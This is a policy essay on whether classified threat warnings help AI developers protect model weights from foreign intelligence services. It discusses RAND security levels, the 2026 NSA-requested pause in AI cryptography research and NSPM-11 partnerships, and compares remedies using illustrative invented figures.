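The government's fullest reply came in February 2013 from Andy Ozment, a White House cybersecurity official, as reported in Federal News Network's *White House seeks to shed the risk-averse cyber information sharing culture*. He accepted that a secret may lose its value if an agency shares it too widely and attackers change their methods. But he said that secrets are rarely useful if nobody shares them, so the administration had decided to accept more risk with the information it collected and give companies more of it, sooner.

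Ozment also said that companies running critical infrastructure complained to officials "time and again" that their one person with a clearance received the threat information but had no operational ability to respond. The security chief in the running example is in the same position, which was evidently common more than a decade ago. At other companies, the technical staff got the details but never saw the wider threat.

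The White House's answer was to issue more clearances, after a break of about 18 months in Homeland Security's programme, and to have cleared providers protect everyone else. Ozment thought these industries had far too many people to clear them all. The use of cleared providers ended when CISA closed its classified service, and AI developers now face the problem it was supposed to solve.

He also warned that no amount of shared information would help an organisation without basic defences. He compared it to giving a guard a photograph of a wanted man when the base has roads that nobody has mapped. Together with the Carnegie Mellon study, this suggests that lists of secret indicators most help companies with middling defences, because the best-defended companies already know much of what is on the lists and the worst-defended cannot use them.

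The Pentagon built a classified network, DIBnet, to send secrets to defence contractors, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, its real value turned out to be collaboration among the companies that used it. A security chief who cannot discuss a warning with anyone at his own company might discuss it with a cleared counterpart at another, if the agency allowed it.

### Why the public cases may mislead

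Publicly known cases probably overrepresent failures. A company that shut intruders out after a warning has little reason to mention that it was ever in danger, while a failure may become public through a sale of stolen data, a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry. As a hypothetical example, suppose agencies warned 100 companies and 60 of them shut the intruders out. If one in 20 successes and half of the failures became known, the public would hear of three successes and 20 failures, and conclude that warnings rarely work.

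The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Lynn announced the trial's success before anyone had evaluated it, the NSA reports billions of blocked connections in a leaflet, and Dragos published the Littleton case because it ended well. Officials and suppliers choose which successes to release, and they are unlikely to choose one where the company would have found the intruder anyway.

No one has published a comparison of companies that received a warning with similar companies that did not. Without one, even a confirmed clean-up doesn't show that the warning made the difference. In Littleton, for example, an engineer might have noticed the intruders a month later without it. The 2011 trial came closest to such a test because the researchers asked what the companies already knew. They found that only two of the 52 detections depended on information the companies didn't already have.

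An agency could learn something about the effect of warnings by studying delays that already occur, since it would be wrong to withhold warnings from half of the victims as an experiment. Some companies hear within days, while others wait months for two agencies to agree on what to declassify. If the same foreign service had broken into companies in both groups in similar ways, the agency could compare how long the intruders stayed after it first knew about them, and how much they took. It would have to adjust for severity, because officials probably move fastest on the worst cases.

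Congress could ask for simpler figures now. The inspectors general already count the clearances that agencies grant for sharing threat information. They could also count how many companies an agency warned about a particular intrusion, how many of those then found it, and how many days that took. Annual totals would not identify a company or a source.

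## Whether classified warnings can change security practice at AI developers

Suppose the engineers in the running example find ckpt-sync-07 in their own logs, trace the rest of the intrusion and remove it all in one weekend. The foreign service still wants the model and now knows the cluster well, so the developer needs better defences as well as a successful clean-up. To take invented numbers, if the service has a 20% chance each year of getting back into an unchanged cluster, its chance of doing so within three years is 49%. If better defences cut the yearly chance to 5%, the three-year chance falls to 14%.

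To lower the yearly chance of a successful intrusion, the company has to change what it spends money on, how its staff work, or both. It might hire ten more security engineers, or build a separate network before it trains the next model. Its researchers might stop leaving keys in shared folders and start asking before they give a new program access to the weights. These habits lower the yearly chance only if researchers still follow them six months after the warning.

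Each of these changes requires a different number of people to believe in the danger. The 40 engineers can close one intrusion by following orders for a few weeks. Reallocating money requires convincing the chief executive and perhaps the board. Changing daily habits requires convincing hundreds of researchers, most of whom will never speak to the security chief.

A classified warning will convince few people at the company, because the head of security cannot repeat it, but it can prompt him to search for an intrusion. If the search succeeds, he can show the board, for example, that an account meant for copying checkpoints read the finished model at 3 a.m. from a machine it should not have been using. That evidence is a much better argument for a bigger budget than any hint about a meeting with the FBI. If the search finds nothing, he has only a warning he cannot share and an expensive failed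 search, and he may struggle to defend his existing budget.

The agency could change this by briefing the chief executive, since one informed person who controls the budget is probably enough to change how it is spent. But the chief executive couldn't tell the researchers why they should change their habits either, so the briefing would affect those habits much less than it would affect spending.

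### The case against lasting change

A sceptic would say that AI developers are especially unlikely to change their security practice in response to classified warnings. Few of their staff hold clearances, so almost nobody could be told the reason for a new rule. Their researchers are used to sharing work freely. Their systems change every week, so a warning soon goes out of date. The defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service also take years to build.

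The shortage of cleared staff makes it harder to change employees' habits than to change budgets. Companies make many large spending decisions on the advice of a few people, and most employees never learn why. Habits are harder to change because nobody can watch every engineer, but people can learn them without knowing what prompted them. Few office workers could say which break-in led their employer to require a code from their phone at every login, but they enter it because the system won't let them in otherwise. The security chief should therefore prefer changes that software can enforce to changes that depend on people remembering their training.

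The objection about research culture is weaker than it was a few years ago, because developers now keep many of their own staff away from sensitive work. In November 2026, Constantin summarised a *Financial Times* investigation that described "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI, which also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

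The companies have also hired people who are used to working with secrets. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, in which they watch the company's own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups might pressure employees.

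Developers can work in compartments, but it is less clear that classified warnings caused them to do so. OpenAI hired its head of corporate security, and Anthropic set up its council, before the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room came to light, so that incident cannot explain either decision. A private warning might explain them, but so might ordinary commercial caution, since a company with a valuable secret has reasons to keep it from rivals as well as from spies.

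Most of these measures also protect rooms and conversations. They would make it harder for a visitor to overhear plans for the next model, but ckpt-sync-07 does not need physical entry. A researcher inside the closed building may still have a program that can read every copy of the weights. An advisory council can explain to a chief executive how a foreign intelligence service thinks, and a former intelligence officer on it might know whom to call at the NSA, but neither can tell an engineer which account to check.

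The sceptic is right that weekly changes soon make the details of a warning out of date. By spring the company may have retired the ckpt-sync-07 account, moved its job to another program and replaced half the machines it used, in which case a rule written for that account would protect nothing.

But frequent change can also help the defenders. Engineers usually create new machines and accounts from templates, files that specify how each one should be set up. If the chief has the template changed so that new accounts cannot read weights without approval, the safer setting will spread through the cluster as new accounts replace old ones. A power company whose equipment lasts for 30 years can't improve its defences that way. Staff and intruders would also be unlikely to notice the change on a cluster where somebody edits the templates every week. The danger is that teams in a hurry will ask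 for exceptions, and that most accounts will have one after a year.

### Defences that take years

The objection about time is the hardest to answer, and RAND's scale of five security levels helps show how much of it is true. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 is enough to stop amateurs, and level 2 is enough to stop professional hackers who try many targets and take what they can. At level 3, a developer should withstand criminal gangs and most disloyal employees.

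RAND's top two levels concern states. Level 4 is meant to stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence service, which RAND estimates would involve roughly 100 skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The reviews published in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A developer that receives a warning about a foreign service therefore faces an attacker at least one level above its defences.

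RAND lists some measures that it considered urgent and achievable within about a year, and other projects that developers should start early because they will take much longer. A warning could speed up some of these efforts far more than others.

| Measure | RAND's timing | What a warning could hasten |
|---|---|---|
| Give fewer people and programs access to the weights | Urgent | Most of the work, because the search has already listed who and what has access |
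| Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | Urgent | The start, and the finish too if the chief executive delays other projects |
| Run a programme to detect disloyal staff | Urgent | The hiring, but not the staff's willingness to report colleagues |
| Physically limit how fast data can leave | Start early | A trial on the cluster that holds the most valuable model |
| Train and study models on a completely isolated network | Start early | The decision to build it, with most of the work still to come |
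| Build hardware that runs a model but cannot release its weights | Start early | Very little, because chip makers would have to design it |

The urgent measures would give the foreign service fewer accounts to steal and fewer places to look, but they would not take the company to level 5. Some of the long projects depend on suppliers who have not heard the warning, and the chief cannot tell them about it. He could ask a chip maker for better protection only as any other customer could.

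A classified warning can also bring forward security projects that take years, which is a stronger answer to the sceptic than the quick measures. Starting a three-year project one year earlier is worthwhile, provided that the company doesn't lose interest once its engineers have closed the intrusion. The security chief should seek the money while the chief executive is still focused on the intrusion, and should ask for a signed contract for a new network, because that is harder to cancel than a promise to improve security.

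### The pause in cryptography research

In 2026, the NSA privately asked companies to halt AI research that might break encryption. This is the closest public test of whether a private request from an intelligence agency can change a developer's behaviour. VandeHei outlined the story in December, and other accounts give more detail on what the companies knew, what they stopped and what they lost by stopping.

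Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, the developers had not cracked encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

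The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily halt cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency is also considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency has already sent its proposals to the companies.

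This case is evidence against the view that AI developers can't keep a secret or stop profitable research. The matter stayed private for months, and three rival companies stopped or restricted the same line of work. One of Reuters' sources said the pause has delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A company that accepts such a delay might also accept a three-day halt to replace keys.

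The comparison with a classified warning is imperfect, though, partly because the developers had made the discoveries themselves. Unlike the security chief's colleagues, their executives did not have to take an intelligence officer's word for the danger.

Stopping work is also much easier than building something. A manager can halt a research project with one message and check afterwards whether people are still using the models for it. Engineers rebuilding a cluster's defences have to get thousands of decisions right over many months, and they will get some wrong if they don't know the reason for the work. The pause is therefore decent evidence that a developer will delay a release or a training run at an agency's request, but not much evidence that it would build an isolated network.

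The companies may not have felt free to refuse, either. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An agency that can delay a developer's next product can get it to comply without persuading it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw it, though he also called encryption "a little bit of special case". He might be less accommodating if asked to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new network for reasons he could not be told.

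Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the same research, and nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. This is a strong objection to the pause, but it does not apply to model weights. Nobody can rediscover a particular model's weights the way they could a theorem, so a foreign service has to steal them or pay to train its own model. Secrecy can therefore protect weights for as long as they are valuable.

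### Where the developers did rebuild

In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI are rebuilding some defences by moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that the developers found. The companies had planned to finish the move several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done sooner.

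This is the best public evidence that developers can bring forward a large security project when they take a threat seriously. It also weakens the claim that major defences always take years. To change encryption across a company, staff must find every program that uses the old methods, including suppliers' programs, and test each one before switching it over. Like reducing access to model weights, this work is slow and dull, and it interrupts other people.

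But NIST had already published the replacement methods, so the developers only had to install them. They would not have that advantage with an isolated training network, because some of RAND's level 5 measures require products that nobody has invented yet. The companies have also announced a date for the change but have not yet met it.

It is hard to tell how much of the hurry came from private knowledge and how much from the public warning. The NSA and American technology firms announced on 2 December that important encryption methods were weaker than believed. Anthropic and OpenAI published their new timetable three days later, though they may have decided on it long before. According to Geo News, the announcement also prompted Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their own moves to stronger encryption.

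Google had taken part in the private conversations, though less than the others. If Reuters has the sequence right, it sped up its defences only after the government had spoken publicly. The private information may not have persuaded it, or it may have held back because rushing to replace its encryption in the summer would have publicly revealed what it knew. The security chief faces the same difficulty with ckpt-sync-07, since a company that protects itself too visibly can give the secret away.

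Whatever Google's reasons were, the private request stopped research at three companies, including Google, while the public announcement prompted Google and Mozilla to strengthen their encryption sooner. An agency that wants a whole industry to improve its defences should therefore publish whatever it can. Private warnings make more sense for a danger that only one company can act on.

### What the staff heard

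To learn from the pause, a security chief who has to give orders without explaining them would most need to know what ordinary researchers were told when it began. The public record includes only part of one company's instructions.

The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break encryption. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* quotes more of his internal message, in which he told staff to "tread carefully" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in a programming language that runs about 70% of the web. Emergency fixes had come out on 21 October, and some organisations had taken their websites offline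 as attackers tried to exploit the flaws.

OpenAI restricted research on breaking encryption to people with a need to know, and told other staff not to ask the models about cryptography or let them explore the subject freely. Researchers can follow such an order without knowing about any conversation with the NSA.

In the published accounts of his message, Chen gave a true reason that would have justified the order by itself. He also used a recent public event that every researcher would remember. The full message has not been published, so it is not publicly known whether he mentioned the NSA. If he did not, OpenAI used much the same method the chief would use in citing an FBI alert to justify replacing keys.

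Even less is known about the other companies. Anthropic and Google may have told their cryptographers everything, or only that the work had to stop. It is unclear whether any part of the NSA's request was formally classified or whether the companies just agreed to keep quiet. If nothing was classified, a research chief could have explained the whole request to his staff, and the case would be weaker evidence about classified warnings.

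The instructions may not have been the same everywhere. Chen's list of forbidden subjects included lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the newer encryption methods. The day news of his message broke, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on that subject, with results its unreleased models had helped find. Anthropic said that the papers had no practical consequences for today's security and that the weaknesses it had reported to the government were unrelated to them. The NSA may not have objected to the papers, or OpenAI may have been more cautious in deciding what to forbid. An OpenAI researcher who knew only the rule would have had trouble understanding why a rival could publish on a subject he wasn't allowed to ask a model about.

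Chen's message also reached a reporter. The secret had held while only officials and a limited group at the companies knew it. Managers then had to turn it into an instruction for researchers, and that instruction was among the first parts of the story to appear in the press. The cleared security chief should assume that any unusual order to his 40 engineers may leak too. He can't prevent a leak, but he can write the order so that it would reveal nothing and embarrass nobody if a newspaper printed it.

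Reuters' two sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated by the pause. The government could classify the work of some who are not American and then forbid them to read it. If the NSA does adopt such a rule, a foreign engineer elsewhere in the company might wonder whether reporting a strange login will get him removed from the investigation. Before a warning arrives, the chief should promise that people who find something in the company's own logs can keep working on it unless the law prevents it.

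### What NSPM-11 offers

The memorandum the president signed on 5 June 2026 gives agencies a more regular way to help developers than urgent private requests. Under section 4(c), the NSA's AI Security Center and the departments responsible for defence, energy and intelligence must form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The section lets the agencies choose what to offer. Besides the threat intelligence, vetting help and technical support mentioned earlier, the White House listed exercises in which government and company staff attack a system together to find its weaknesses, better protection for data centres, and joint research that companies cannot do alone.

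Joint exercises that attack the company's own systems may be the most useful part for a developer with few cleared staff. Suppose the NSA knows from a secret source that a foreign service steals the credentials of programs that copy checkpoints. It could include that technique as one of 20 in an exercise at the developer. The engineers would see the attack succeed, write down how it worked and fix the weakness without hearing what the foreign service had done. They could then discuss the reason for the fix with anyone. The agency would have to choose the other 19 techniques carefully, so that an insider working for the foreign service could not guess which one had prompted the exercise.

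Joint research could complete some of the many unfinished level 5 projects. The NSA has spent decades isolating networks and preventing equipment from leaking information. If it helped design hardware that keeps weights from leaving a cluster, every developer could use the result, including those that had never received a warning.

Help with vetting is more limited. The agencies could check whether a new cluster engineer had ties to a foreign service, which might have kept out one of the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic described. But the engineer would still lack a clearance, and the memorandum does not create a right to one. Staff may also dislike their employer sending their names to an intelligence agency. A developer that uses the offer should tell applicants so before they accept a job.

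The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026. Two public events around that time fit the aims of section 4(c), but neither is clearly a result of it. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation, the only kind of attack the section mentions by name. In October Anthropic stopped its cryptography work at the NSA's request. Agencies had shared threat information and made private requests long before the memorandum, so they might have made the accusations and the request anyway. They could also have met the deadline through confidential agreements, which developers would have little reason to publicize. The deadline is therefore a poor measure of success. A better one would be how many developers have a named contact at the AI Security Center who can reach them at any hour.

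Companies join the partnerships voluntarily, and the government's commitment is fragile. The memorandum gives developers no rights enforceable in court, and the work depends on funding from Congress. In another section, the president ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year for several purposes, including sharing threat intelligence. That is sensible, because spies would still want a company's weights during a contract dispute. But an agency head would have to report the exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and might not want to grant one to a company that the president had just criticised.

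### Comparing the remedies

The proposals for improving matters try to fix different parts of the same chain. An agency has to notice an intrusion, a usable warning has to reach the company before the intruders finish copying, and the engineers have to stop them. The share of attempted thefts that warnings prevent is roughly

s × d × e

Here, s is the share of attempts that the agencies notice, d is the share of noticed attempts for which a warning arrives in time, and e is the chance that the engineers then stop the theft. The values of e below come from the earlier calculation, in which informed engineers succeeded 80% of the time and engineers who had to search for their own evidence succeeded 50% of the time. All the figures are invented.

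| Situation | s | d | e | Thefts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow warnings, uninformed engineers | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Faster warnings | 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Informed engineers | 30% | 50% | 80% | 12% |
| Faster warnings and informed engineers | 30% | 80% | 80% | 19.2% |

Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center is mainly a way of raising d. A fusion centre brings together information from several agencies, and often companies, so analysts can compare it in one place. It could also give sources some protection. If three developers reported the same hostile address, the centre could warn a fourth without revealing that the NSA knew about it first.

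The centre's weakness is that it may only deliver the secret more quickly to the same one person. If it cannot declassify anything, the security chief would still have 40 uncleared engineers and a list of things he may not tell them. Reports from other developers also could not disguise the source of the name ckpt-sync-07, because it exists at only one company. To be worth its cost, the centre would need officials who can approve wording for uncleared staff within hours, on behalf of the agencies that own the information.

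The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a similar centre in *AI Integrity*, with real-time alerts and analysis of who was behind each attack. The best objection is that the alerts might leave out the details engineers need. Knowing the adversary helps a board understand how determined the attacker is, but an engineer gains more from an account name or an address, which is what the agency most wants to hide in a case like the running example. Engineers might only learn to ignore a steady stream of alerts without such details, as companies in other industries complained.

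CSET also wants the government to share more of what it knows about threats to AI companies. It realistically concedes that some of this intelligence will be too sensitive to share, but that includes many of the cases that matter most. For example, a well-placed informant inside a foreign service could reveal a theft that the victim had missed.

More clearances would raise e, because an informed engineer can go straight to the right account. But the law makes it hard to clear staff who have no classified work, and many of the best engineers are foreign. Even if Congress removed those obstacles, each additional person who knew about a warning could give it away, and the cleared engineers would have to keep secrets from the colleagues they work beside. Clearing two people who administer the logs would probably bring most of the benefit. Clearing 20 would add little, since an agency worried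 about its source might not agree to brief them all.

The June memorandum may slightly widen access to classified warnings at AI companies. In it, the president told agencies to set up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help with national security problems. If an engineer who looks after a training cluster joined the reserve and received a clearance for that work, an agency might be able to brief him about his own employer much sooner. The agency would still have to decide that he needed to know the information.

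### Security that needs no warning

Strong baseline security means protections that a company keeps in place whether or not anyone has warned it. They include short-lived keys, few accounts with access to the weights, logs kept for a long time and strict limits on outgoing data. If these stopped 30% of attempted thefts, they would prevent more thefts than warnings do in the best row of the table. They would also work against intruders no agency had noticed.

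Good baseline security also makes warnings more useful. If the developer prevents 30% of thefts by itself and warnings stop 7.5% of the rest, about 35% of thefts are prevented in total. If limits on outgoing data also slow the copying enough to raise d to 80%, the total rises to about 38% without any change in how the government handles secrets. Keeping logs for longer would raise e too, because the engineers could look further back for evidence.

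The comparison depends heavily on s. If agencies notice 90% of attempts, fast warnings to informed engineers would prevent about 58%, and the government should put far more effort into delivering those warnings. Nobody knows the true figure, since even the agencies can't count the operations they miss. A developer deciding how to spend its own money should be cautious about relying on a number it can't check or improve.

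There are serious reasons not to rely on baseline security alone. Developers have had RAND's recommendations since 2024, and in December 2026 two of the richest were still no higher than level 3. Strict controls slow researchers down, and a company that adopts them may fall behind a rival that does not. General advice has evidently not overcome those incentives, but a frightening private briefing might. A state willing to spend $1 billion may also get through any defenses a company can build today, and a warning could then be the only way to discover the intrusion.

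The government has other ways to push developers, and it can use most of them openly. In the same memorandum, the president ordered basic security practices for AI used in national security. These would not automatically cover a commercial cluster, but agencies could ask suppliers to follow them wherever the suppliers store the weights of a model the government uses. If the NSA already examines unreleased models, as VandeHei reports, it could also ask how well their developers protect them. A common published standard would reduce developers' fear of falling behind, because their rivals would have to meet it too. It would also be fairer than a secret standard, which a developer would struggle to challenge in public.

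A developer with limited money should first pay for controls that software can enforce, then for keeping logs for at least a year, and then for getting one or two of the people who run those logs cleared, if it can find a lawful sponsor. Classified warnings could then serve the narrower purpose they are suited to, alerting a well-defended company to an intruder who got in anyway. If a warning identifies an account, someone allowed to know the account's name can look it up the same day.
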